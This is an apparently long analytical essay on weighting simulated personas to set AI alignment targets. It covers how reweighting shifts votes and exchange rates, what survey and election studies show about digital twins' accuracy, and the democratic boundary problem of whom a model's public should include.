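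Now let X mean saving some number of lives in one region, and Y saving the same number in another. Assume a slope of 0.25 combined spreads, so that doubling the number of lives raises utility by 0.17. One life in the first region is then worth 1.65 in the second if the two groups of personas have equal weights, and 0.60 if the weights are 30 and 70 per cent. A 10-point change in the vote therefore changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7. That factor would be 12 with a slope of 0.1, and 1.3 with a slope of 1.

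By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life requires a utility difference of only 0.58 with a slope of 0.25. A model with that difference would choose Japanese lives over an equal number of American ones 72 per cent of the time. A moderate preference can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate if the model responds weakly to the number of lives. Anyone who publishes such a rate should publish the slope too. If the slopes for the two nationalities differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are compared, so no single figure describes it.

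### Leaving out independents

The simulated citizen assembly used a coin toss to assign parties, which left out independents. The effect of leaving them out on the target utility depends on how independents vote.

The table below uses illustrative figures, not poll results. It assumes an electorate of 28 per cent Democrats, 28 per cent Republicans and 44 per cent independents. On the first question, 85 per cent of Democrats, 25 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of independents choose the carbon tax. On the second, whether to open party primaries to all voters, support is 45 per cent in both parties and 80 per cent among independents.

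| Electorate | Carbon tax | Open primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Half Democrats, half Republicans | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 28% Democrats, 28% Republicans, 44% independents | 52.8% | 60.4% |
| 26% Democrats, 30% Republicans, 44% independents | 51.6% | 60.4% |

Adding the independents gives them 44 per cent of the total weight. The groups differ by at most 60 points in their support for the carbon tax, so the new weights can shift average support by at most 26 points. The actual shift is a fall of 2.2 points. When the two parties are equal in size, the shift is the independents' share multiplied by the difference between their support and the average of the two parties, or 0.44 × (0.50 − 0.55).

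On open primaries, independents differ from both parties, and including them reverses the result. The coin toss is therefore least reliable on questions where party supporters share an interest that other voters don't. On the carbon tax, shifting weight between the parties has more effect per point. Moving 2 points of weight from Democrats to Republicans lowers the tax's score by another 1.2 points.

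A developer also has to decide how to classify independents who lean towards a party. Counting them as supporters of that party would shrink the independent group. The target would hardly change if leaners answer like the party's other supporters, but a language model prompted to answer as a Democrat may give firmer answers than a real leaner would.

### How different are the parties' targets?

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play politicians, and the results give a rough idea of how far whole sets of utilities can differ. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of US politics, had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, the lowest of any pair.

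If the scores follow a bell curve, two lists with correlation r order a fraction arccos(r)/π of all pairs of items differently. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez lists would differ on about 6 per cent of pairs, and the Sanders and Trump lists on about 46 per cent. Two unrelated lists would differ on 50 per cent.

A target that mixes two such lists moves much less than this when the weights change. Suppose a developer puts the Sanders and Trump scores on the same scale and takes a weighted average. Changing Sanders's weight from 60 to 40 per cent produces two targets that have a correlation of 0.94 and order about 11 per cent of pairs differently. If Ocasio-Cortez took Trump's place, the same change would reverse only about 1 per cent of pairs. There can still be many reversals when the correlation is high, since 11 per cent of the assembly's 69,378 possible pairs would be more than 7,000.

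Real electorates probably differ less than these politicians do, because each party's supporters disagree among themselves. The language model may exaggerate the differences between famous partisans, and its knowledge cutoff was December 2023, so its answers may not reflect later changes in their positions.

### From the target to the trained model

A change in the target need not change the trained model by the same amount. A model that exactly matches soft labels changes as much as the vote does, while one that learns only which option won changes only when the winner does.

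RLHF can fall between these two cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's learned score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability, and one of them wins 55 per cent of the vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer scores 0.20 higher than the other. The trained model then picks it 55 per cent of the time if β is 1, but 88 per cent of the time if β is 10. With β at 10, changing the groups' weights from equal to 30 and 70 per cent would lower the answer's vote by 10 points, to 45 per cent, and the rate at which the model picks it by 76 points, to 12 per cent.

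*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that should maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Under the paper's assumptions, the best model always chooses the option with the higher weighted sum, however small the difference. Changing the weights then changes the model's behaviour only on questions where it changes which option has the higher sum. The paper also shows that when two options are nearly tied, a model needs ever larger parameters to choose with certainty, so real models would remain less decisive.

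### Experiments that changed the raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested how the mix of raters affects classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. They started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 human judgements of whether it was offensive. They simulated lenient raters, who were 5 to 30 points less likely than the humans to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters, who were more likely by the same amount. The target population had equal numbers of each type, while lenient raters made up two thirds of one unbalanced pool and three quarters of another. When the types were furthest apart, the formula at the start of this section gives shifts in the target of about 10 points for the first pool and 15 for the second.

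As the gap between the rater types grew, classifiers trained on the unbalanced pools gave probabilities further from the human shares. They were still about as accurate on yes-or-no labels as classifiers trained on a balanced pool. Eckman and colleagues post-stratified by duplicating the strict raters' answers, which removed the error in the probabilities. An evaluation that checks only whether the model picks the majority label could therefore miss the effect of the weights.

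Duplicating answers did not help with hate speech, where the balanced pool often gave worse probabilities than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and to their simulation design. The benchmark may also explain some of it, because the study compares the classifier with the original human share, not the balanced population's. If no human called a tweet hateful and the lenient and strict types differ from the humans by 20 points, lenient raters stay at zero and strict ones rise to 20 per cent. The balanced population would then average 10 per cent, but the benchmark would still be zero. On tweets that divided the human raters, duplication appeared to help with hate speech too.

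In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 1,095 real people in the United States and Germany. They trained seven language models separately on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

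These are the effects of replacing one group entirely with another, a change of 100 percentage points in the weights. If the effect is proportional, correcting a pool from 60 per cent men to 50 per cent would lower the toxicity score by only about 0.0035. Members of the same group agreed little with one another, which limits how much replacing one group with another can change the score. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

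The models' behaviour differed in the opposite direction from the ratings they were trained on. Women rated the same answers as more toxic than men did, but the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers. Conservative and Black participants gave higher scores for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Training on a stricter group's ratings can make a model behave more strictly, so a developer cannot infer the change in behaviour directly from a change in average ratings.

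How the ratings were combined affected toxicity more than whose ratings were used. Compared with the original models, training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

Sana and colleagues found that demographic weighting had a larger effect in larger models. They gave each model a point for every competitor whose answer the judge ranked lower. The weighted pool's average score exceeded the unweighted pool's by 0.038 points at 1 billion parameters and by 0.076 at 8 billion. Some of this gain may come from equalising raters rather than from the demographic weights. In the unweighted pool, people who supplied more comparisons had more influence, while the weighted scheme gave all raters equal influence before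 applying the demographic weights.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the shares of real people who gave each answer to US opinion questions. Jo measured the error as how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the human shares. The trained model's error was 0.13 on new questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model across all questions. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced its error to 0.17. Much of the improvement from training could therefore come from learning that people disagree, which the model would learn under almost any demographic weights.

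Training on one topic usually improved the match on others, and training on politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions. But Jo found no discernible change in free-form answers, even to questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. A developer could therefore change the demographic weights and shift the model's multiple-choice answers without changing what it tells users about the same subjects.

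Prompting is not a reliable alternative to retraining. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models, the scoring functions used in RLHF, poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups. Prompting the models to favour a group's preferences was not enough to correct this.

### A sensitivity table

Reweighting needs no new answers, so a developer could publish the effect of several sets of weights. The table below illustrates this with the assumed figures from the earlier examples.

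| Question | Change of weights | Vote | Utility difference | The winner changes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 50/50 to 30/70 | 55% to 45% | 0.13 to −0.13 | the first group falls below 40% |
| Carbon tax | Two-party draw to one with 44% independents | 55% to 52.8% | 0.13 to 0.07 | Democrats fall below 23%, with independents still at 44% |
| Open primaries | Two-party draw to one with 44% independents | 45% to 60.4% | −0.13 to 0.26 | independents exceed 14%, with the parties equal |

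The last column may be the most useful to a critic who disagrees with the developer's weights, because it shows whether the disagreement affects the result. For two groups, the vote ties when the first group's weight is (0.5 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

A full target has thousands of questions, so the developer could print the questions with the closest votes and the largest shifts, and put the rest in a data file. For each alternative set of weights, a summary could give the total variation distance, the average and largest shifts in the vote, the share of pairs whose winner changes, and the largest change in any exchange rate. The alternatives should include those a reasonable critic might prefer, such as another official count, trimmed weights or, for an international public, different country weights.

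The table should also give a margin of error for each shift. Both targets use the same answers, so chance affects the shift less than the vote. With 50 personas in each of the two groups, the 55 per cent vote has a standard error of 4.3 points and the 10-point shift has a standard error of 1.7 points. The simulated assembly's six personas per question are too few to estimate group rates, so the developer would need larger panels or the multilevel model of outcome scores described earlier.

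Measuring the effect on behaviour requires retraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every alternative. The developer could train one set of models on the published weights and another on the alternative that moves the target most. Each set should contain several models that differ only in their random seeds, because two training runs on the same data can give different results. The table can show the shift in the models' choices beside the shift in the target, with a separate column for free-form answers.

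Another design lets developers change the composition after training. In *Jury Learning* (2022), as described in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict each rater's judgement from the text and the rater's traits. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury and combines its members' predicted judgements. A critic could enter different weights and see the new output, though the result would still depend on how well the model predicts each group's judgements.

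## Can weights correct simulated answers that are wrong?

Changing the weights doesn't change the answers being averaged. If the personas in a cell don't answer like the real people in it, the average can be wrong even when every cell has the right weight.

Let w_g be the true population share of cell g and ŵ_g its share in the weighted panel. Let p_g be the rate at which real people in the cell choose an option, and p̂_g the rate at which the personas choose it. The error in the overall vote is then the sum of two parts:

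Σ ŵ_g p̂_g − Σ w_g p_g = Σ (ŵ_g − w_g) p̂_g + Σ w_g (p̂_g − p_g)

The first part is composition error, from cells having the wrong shares, and the second is within-cell error, from personas giving the wrong answers. Post-stratification sets every ŵ_g equal to w_g, so it removes composition error but leaves within-cell error unchanged.

Suppose that 40 per cent of adults are young, and that 70 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of older people choose the carbon tax, so real support is 52 per cent. A developer polls a simulated panel that is half young, using a language model that overstates support by 10 points in both groups. The unweighted result is 65 per cent, which includes 3 points of composition error and 10 points of within-cell error. Weighting removes the composition error but not the within-cell error, so the weighted result is 62 per cent.

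Weighting can also make the result worse. If the model understated support by 10 points in both groups, the unweighted panel would give 45 per cent, because its excess of young personas would offset part of the error. Correcting the age shares would lower the result to 42 per cent, further from the truth.

The choice of cells determines whether an error counts as within-cell error or composition error. In the example of two states with coin-toss parties, each state had the wrong mix of Democrats and Republicans. This is within-cell error if the cells are states, but if they are combinations of state and party, it is composition error and weights can remove it. A developer can therefore correct more by weighting on more variables, provided that each persona has a recorded value for them and the true shares are known. But if a language model wrongly predicts how a 40-year-old Republican in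 Ohio would answer, no set of census cells can correct that.

### Twins of real survey respondents

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, came close to isolating within-cell error in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew has a standing panel of randomly selected US adults. For three surveys between January and April 2026, it built a "digital twin" of each of several thousand panelists, a persona with that person's own profile. Pew could then apply survey weights to the twins as it would to people. The twins and the people therefore had almost the same composition, so differences between their results came almost entirely from their answers.

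The profiles were much more detailed than census records. They included religious attendance, county of residence, past votes and 71 answers from an earlier survey, such as whether most people can be trusted. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added notes on each person. Each twin answered one question at a time and could see its own previous answers.

Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results still differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of them. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Pew gives an average error of 16 points for Republicans, 14 for Democrats and 15 for Black adults. Group errors are usually larger than overall ones, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Small groups of human respondents also add sampling error, but with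 several hundred people this is only a few points, well below 15.

Some simulated answers were nearly unanimous. Pew Research Center reports that 98 per cent of the twins said China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 per cent of adults. On 47 per cent of the questions, at least one answer option attracted no twins, which never happened in the human surveys.

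Weights cannot correct answers like these. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in it. To bring 98 per cent down to 42, a developer would have to give 58 per cent of the total weight to the 2 per cent of twins who answered differently, which would cut the effective sample size to about 6 per cent of the original. All the twins said China's influence has been growing, compared with 62 per cent of adults, so no weights could bring the twins' figure down to 62.

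Weights that correct the error on one question can also increase the error on another. In January, 46 per cent of the twins approved of President Trump's performance, compared with 37 per cent of adults. Cutting the Republican share of the panel from just under half to 37 per cent would correct this. But the twins also understated the share of adults who accept immigration officers covering their faces at work, at 17 per cent instead of 38. The new weights would lower the twins' figure to about 14 per cent. Even a panel of only Republican twins would reach just 35 per cent.

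### Exaggerated differences and party weights

The composition part of the error formula contains the personas' answers, p̂_g, not the real ones. If the personas exaggerate the gap between two groups, a given mistake in the groups' shares causes a larger error in the target. The table illustrates this with party figures from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it. The last column shows how far the overall result would move if a developer shifted 5 points of weight from one party to the other.

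| View | Democrats: people, twins | Republicans: people, twins | Gap: people, twins | Effect of the shift: people, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump (January) | 6%, 7% | 72%, 88% | 66, 81 | 3.3, 4.1 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 9%, 9% | 67%, 93% | 58, 84 | 2.9, 4.2 |
| Conflict will leave Iranians worse off | 56%, 94% | 17%, 13% | 39, 81 | 2.0, 4.1 |
| Acceptable to film immigration officers | 88%, 99% | 60%, 72% | 28, 27 | 1.4, 1.4 |
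| Acceptable for officers to cover their faces | 11%, 1% | 67%, 35% | 56, 34 | 2.8, 1.7 |

On whether the conflict will leave Iranians worse off, changing the party weights moves the simulated target twice as much as it would move a target built from real answers. A critic of assigning parties by coin toss would seem to have found a serious flaw, but much of the effect came from the language model exaggerating the differences between the parties. On face coverings, the twins understated the gap between the parties, so the same check would make the party weights look less important than they are. A developer can't fix both errors by dividing every gap by the same number, because one gap is too large and the other is too small.

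The choice of language model can matter more than any plausible change of weights. For *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), Pew ran the same 6,700 twins on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The models' average errors were similar, at 13.3 and 11.4 points, but their estimates for Republicans were wrong in opposite directions. Among real Republicans, 38 per cent said that their party's members of Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies. The estimate was 73 per cent with GPT-5.1 and 19 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. The two models were accurate on almost entirely different questions, and Pew found no topic on which one was reliably better, so a developer could not choose a model by topic.

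### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections provide a known result that was not in the language model's training data. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, simulated voters in 14 Senate races for *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* It drew 1,000 personas per state from a table with 21 million cells, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

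Five weeks before the election, the simulated forecasts of the margin between the two main parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. Both leaned too far towards Republicans, by 5.7 points for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls. Removing each method's average lean would have reduced the errors to about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls.

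That is a small difference across 14 races, measured against preliminary returns, and Verasight benefits when human surveys do better. Some of the lean may also be composition error, because midterm voters differ from those who voted in 2024. But the result is no evidence that a very detailed set of cells makes up for inaccurate answers.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) combined simulated answers with multilevel regression and post-stratification for the House elections. The personas had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The resulting estimate put Democrats 18.7 points ahead, 10 points more than the polling average. This comparison was with polls rather than the election result, and if House polls leaned towards Republicans by as much as the Senate polls did, the true error was nearer 6 points than 10. Either way, the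 simulation leaned towards Democrats, the opposite direction from Verasight's, so a developer can't assume that simulated publics always lean the same way and subtract a standard correction.

### Why groups look too different or too alike

Verasight's personas got the direction of most differences between groups right but understated their size, while Pew's twins tended to overstate it. Researchers had described such distortions before. As Verasight recounts, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that simulation worked much better for majority groups than for others, and Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated answers varied far less than real ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that language models can make members of an identity group seem more alike than they are.

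Simulated respondents also missed rarer opinions. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises an early Verasight test in which about 3 per cent of people answered "don't know" but simulated respondents almost never did. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight plots options selected by more than 5 per cent of people but fewer than 1 per cent of simulated respondents.

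If every persona gives the most common answer among people like it, the members of each group become too alike, which can either exaggerate or erase differences between groups. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy, simulated support will be 100 and 0 per cent, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100. If the true figures are 60 and 90 per cent, simulated support will be 100 per cent in both groups, and the gap will disappear.

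This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pew's twins had to pick one answer, which turns a 60 per cent chance into a certainty, while Verasight collected probabilities. But when a language model's predictions of how groups differ from the average are uncertain, it may give every group probabilities close to the average. The studies also used different models, profiles and questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

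### Choices, probabilities or one direct question

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compares definite answers with probabilities. Doudkin works at Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, but this is no reason to discount his results, because they count against the usual way of validating such panels.

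His main tests used panels of 500 personas, each with four attributes, and questions from US and German surveys that let people select several options. In one version, he asked each persona to select the options that applied. In another, he asked how likely the persona was to select each one. In a third, he used no personas and asked the language model what share of the population would select each option.

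| Method | Average error over nine comparisons (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personas select options | 12.4 |
| One direct question about the population | 6.3 |
| Personas give probabilities | 5.3 |

In all nine comparisons, the direct question was more accurate than the personas that selected options. Its average error was higher than that of the personas that gave probabilities, although those personas were more accurate in only four of the nine.

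When personas selected options, some common experiences were missing from their answers. With two of five language models, no persona in the US panel reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22 per cent of real respondents. Asking for probabilities avoided this, but the probabilities could be inconsistent. On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to six or seven choices per person, so Doudkin scaled them down to fit the limit. A developer who asks personas for the probability of preferring x to y should also ask for the probability of preferring y to x, and check that the two add up to 1.

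The panels' composition made little difference by comparison. The share of panel members with a given attribute differed from the official target by up to 5.4 points. When Doudkin redrew a US panel to match the full file of personas more closely, the advantage of using probabilities over selected options changed only from 7.3 to 7.4 points.

If one direct question does as well as 500 personas, a match with a published national result is not evidence that the personas behave like people. The model may be recalling or estimating the national figure. The personas are useful only if they also get the differences between groups right, because a developer needs accurate differences to reweight the personas for another population.

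Doudkin tested this with unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. The better of the two persona methods missed by 7.7 points on average, and the direct question missed by 7.5. Using the national figure for every group, with no simulation, missed by 7.0. In this test, a developer who reweighted the personas' group answers would on average have used less accurate numbers than one who assumed the groups were identical.

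### The case for simulated answers

A defender of simulation can reply that within-cell error depends on the method, and that most of these tests used weak methods. A persona with four attributes resembles a stereotype because the language model has little other information, but a developer can supply much more. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an agent, or simulated person, from each transcript. They reported that the agents reproduced people's answers to a long-running US social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

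Interview-based agents also suit the weighting methods described earlier. If the interviewees are a random sample, ordinary survey weights apply to their agents. The developer can ask each agent to make thousands of comparisons, more than any person would sit through, and the interviewees can check some of the answers.

However, rich personal data does not guarantee accuracy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. Each twin was built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the language model without any personal data. Pew's twins also had data on dozens of the person's own attitudes. A two-hour interview may contain information that a list of answers lacks, but a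 developer would need to show this for the questions in the target.

Human data can correct much of the remaining error, as the methods that combine human and simulated answers showed. Doudkin found encouraging results in 30 further demographic groups. His personas' probabilities were at the wrong level but rose and fell between groups much as the human figures did, with typical correlations of 0.79 and 0.86 for the two language models tested. He then used real results from ten groups to estimate one correction per answer option, and applied these corrections to the other groups. The average errors fell from 6.1 and 5.1 points to 4.4 and 2.8, compared with 4.9 for the national figure. However, he chose this method after seeing his first results, and he selected groups that differed widely, which makes high correlations more likely.

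The corrections worked much less well when personas selected options, and the error stayed at about 7 points. For most options, the simulated answers did not vary between groups, so the corrections had no pattern to recover. A developer who plans to correct or reweight simulated answers should therefore collect probabilities instead of selected options.

### Choosing between lives

The most favourable evidence comes from a task that closely resembles a target utility. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked people and GPT-5.4 to read two life stories and say which they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to US figures on age, gender, race, education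 and income. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the human results were public, so it could not have learned them in training.

The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The correlation between two people's choices on the same pair was 0.22. This means GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person 66 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for another person.

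This does not mean that GPT-5.4 understands individuals better than their neighbours do. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life only 74 per cent of the time, and people also disagree with one another. A predictor that always chose the majority's favourite, with as little random variation as GPT-5.4, would reach a correlation of about 0.39. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference for 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

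Setting a target utility also requires knowing the size of the majority, which a model that nearly always picks the favourite will overstate. The observed human split averaged about 71 to 29. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 answered at random about 6 per cent of the time when it reasoned first, so repeated queries on a typical pair would split about 97 to 3. On Thurstone's scale, the difference between the options would then be about 1.9 combined spreads instead of 0.55.

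This distortion need not change exchange rates. If a model multiplies every utility difference by the same factor, the ratio between the value of a longer life and the value of more income stays the same. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its valuations of longevity and of hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its valuations were off by 50 to 150 per cent. Without reasoning, the order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's answers five times as much as people's and in the opposite direction, so a developer would have to present each pair in both orders.

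The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as risk, money and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved the match, which is the most relevant result for weighting. If profiles barely change a model's answers, p̂_g is almost the same in every cell, and the weights have almost no effect. If profiles change the answers in the wrong way, reweighting moves the target in the wrong direction. The study supports using a language model to estimate what a typical American prefers, which is a different task from simulating a population whose groups disagree.

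### Does accuracy on polls carry over to outcomes?

Most of the tests above concern public opinion or voting, while the simulated assembly compared outcomes. Simulations may be less accurate on such comparisons, because pollsters have probably never asked people to make most of them. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that Verasight's simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

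Familiarity may matter less than this suggests. In Pew Research Center's study, more than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and the average error on those was 12 points, the same as for all questions. The life-story choices were new, and GPT-5.4 did fairly well on them.

Some errors may also cancel in a comparison. If a language model overrates every policy by the same amount because it is biased toward polite agreement, subtracting one score from another removes the error. Errors about a single outcome don't cancel, so a model that overestimates public support for carbon taxes will distort every comparison that includes one. Outcomes that affect the respondent personally, such as money or a longer life, resemble the life stories, while policy proposals resemble the poll questions on which simulations have done badly. A developer should therefore expect accuracy to vary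 within a single target and test each kind of outcome separately.

### What a validation on values would need

The direct test is to ask real members of the constituency to answer a random sample of the target's own comparisons. If 2,000 people each answered 40 comparisons, 200 pairs could get 400 answers each. The standard error for an evenly split pair would be 2.5 points, so even a perfect simulation would appear to miss by about 2 points on average. Arletti and colleagues put an online convenience interview at $10. At that rate the survey would cost about $20,000, though a random sample of people would cost more.

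The sample should include extra pairs on which the personas were closely divided or groups disagreed. Otherwise, easy comparisons will dominate the score, as they probably did in the assembly's test questions. The developer should compare vote shares as well as winners, and report the errors in group gaps and exchange rates. For two groups of 200 people each, the gap on one pair has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so conclusions about groups should be based on many pairs.

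The developer should compare every score with those of simpler methods, including the same language model without profiles, one direct question about how the population splits, and the overall human share applied to every group. If the personas don't predict group answers better than the overall share does, the developer has no good reason to reweight them for a different public. Some people should also answer the same pairs twice, so that the developer doesn't blame the personas for failing to predict answers that people don't repeat.

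Deciding what kind of human answer counts as correct is harder. A person's first reaction to a pair of outcomes may differ from their view after reading about the subject and discussing it. A developer who claims that a target reflects considered values should provide information, time and a chance to deliberate to at least part of the human sample before they answer. Personas that match people's quick answers may still not match the answers people give after deliberating.

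As in the life-story study, the human answers should stay unpublished until the simulation is finished. The test results also go out of date. Between January and April 2026, real approval of Trump fell from 37 to 34 per cent while the twins' figure stayed at 46, so Pew Research Center's simulation would have missed the change. A developer who updates the target or switches to another language model should ask people to judge a new sample of comparisons before training on the new answers.

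## Should the population be one nation, the users or all humans?

A developer has to decide whom its personas stand for, even if they answer perfectly. Suppose a company under US law sells one model worldwide. Simulating only people in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity, including many of the model's users. If the company simulates everyone, Americans make up about 4 per cent of the public that sets the model's values, although US law governs the company. Political philosophers call the question of who belongs in the deciding group the boundary problem.

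### A vote can't choose its own voters

The company could ask people which public they want, but it would first have to choose whom to ask. If 40 per cent of Americans and 80 per cent of everyone else wanted a global public, a vote among Americans would produce a national public, while a vote among all humans would produce a global one, with 78 per cent support. A vote to choose between these two electorates would need its own electorate. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) describes this as an infinite regress and concludes that a democracy with boundaries can't be democratic "all the way down".

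Neither a fair voting method nor the mathematics of training determines which population to choose. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a group can decide something democratically and still be the wrong group to decide it. The training formulas that Halpern and colleagues analyse work equally well for Canadians and for all humans.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected by an AI system, including the general public, as a stakeholder. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage of development, and want these weights settled democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. This would take the choice away from the company's engineers, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

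The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should define itself. In 1942 he argued that a society could exclude voters by sex, religion or race and still be a democracy. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, recounts the political scientist Robert Dahl's reply that, on this view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song concludes that democracy includes values as well as procedures, above all the equality of its members, and that those values can guide the choice of voters. A developer can likewise use those values to give reasons for including a group, even though it can't put the question to a neutral vote.

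### Everyone whose interests are affected

Under the all-affected-interests principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Supporters of the principle often cite parliaments that made laws for women without letting them vote, or a state that builds a nuclear power station near a neighbour's border. The political scientist Archon Fung extends the principle to organisations other than states, if their actions regularly or deeply affect people. A large AI company would qualify, because its model affects both users and people who never use it, such as job applicants whose applications are sorted by the model.

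In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle leads to a nearly global electorate. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and on which options were considered. Whether a model's values matter to farmers in Kenya, for example, may depend on whether the developer trains it to give farming advice in Swahili. If the developer waits for that decision before choosing the public, the farmers have no say in it. To avoid this, the developer must include everyone who could be affected by any possible decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but adds that the principle can then no longer be used for its original purpose of drawing boundaries around the electorate.

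Miller objects that a stake in a decision doesn't always bring a right to help make it. Job candidates have a lot at stake when a selection committee meets, but no one thinks they should sit on the committee. They can demand that it consider them fairly. Defenders of the principle can reply that candidates do influence the committee through their applications, but Miller says this changes what "influence" means.

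Miller's objection is weaker against a synthetic public, because nobody takes part in a decision through a persona. A poll of simulated Kenyans is at most a way for the company to consider what Kenyans want, and Miller agrees that affected outsiders are entitled to have their interests considered. He would add that the company could do this in other ways, such as consulting those outsiders.

If people get a say because they have interests at stake, it isn't obvious why someone who relies on the model for medical advice should have the same vote as someone who hardly notices it.

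Different decisions also affect different people, so the principle seems to require a new electorate for each one. This is a problem for a target utility, which gives every outcome a single score. If patients compare outcomes A and B, farmers compare B and C, and investors compare C and A, the majorities may form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The chance of a cycle is 25 per cent with three unrelated electorates and evenly matched outcomes, compared with about 9 per cent for a single large electorate whose members rank the outcomes at random.

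### Everyone who must follow the rules

Under the all-subjected principle, a group should include all the adults its decisions bind. Supporters of the principle appeal to personal autonomy. Someone who can force others to follow rules can dominate them, and a vote gives those people some protection.

The model's values don't bind the company's customers the way US law binds the company. A user in Nairobi who dislikes them can switch to another product, so under this principle, using the model would give most people no claim to a say. The exceptions are people who can't avoid it, such as benefit claimants whose government uses it to assess their claims. The philosopher Ludvig Beckman distinguishes people who are legally bound by rules from people whom an institution can coerce. The claimants belong to the second group, because the state enforces decisions shaped by the model's values, even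 though those values aren't law. They could live in any country whose government buys the model.

Goodin argued in 2016 that even this principle has global reach, because states now pass laws against terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur. Miller replies that a foreign law with no practical effect on someone's life doesn't threaten that person's autonomy. Where such laws go too far, he thinks states should stop making them and cooperate with each other instead.

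A similar disagreement could arise about AI. A model that people are free to ignore doesn't subject them to anything. If one model became the only practical way to apply for jobs or get legal advice, the case for including its users would be much stronger.

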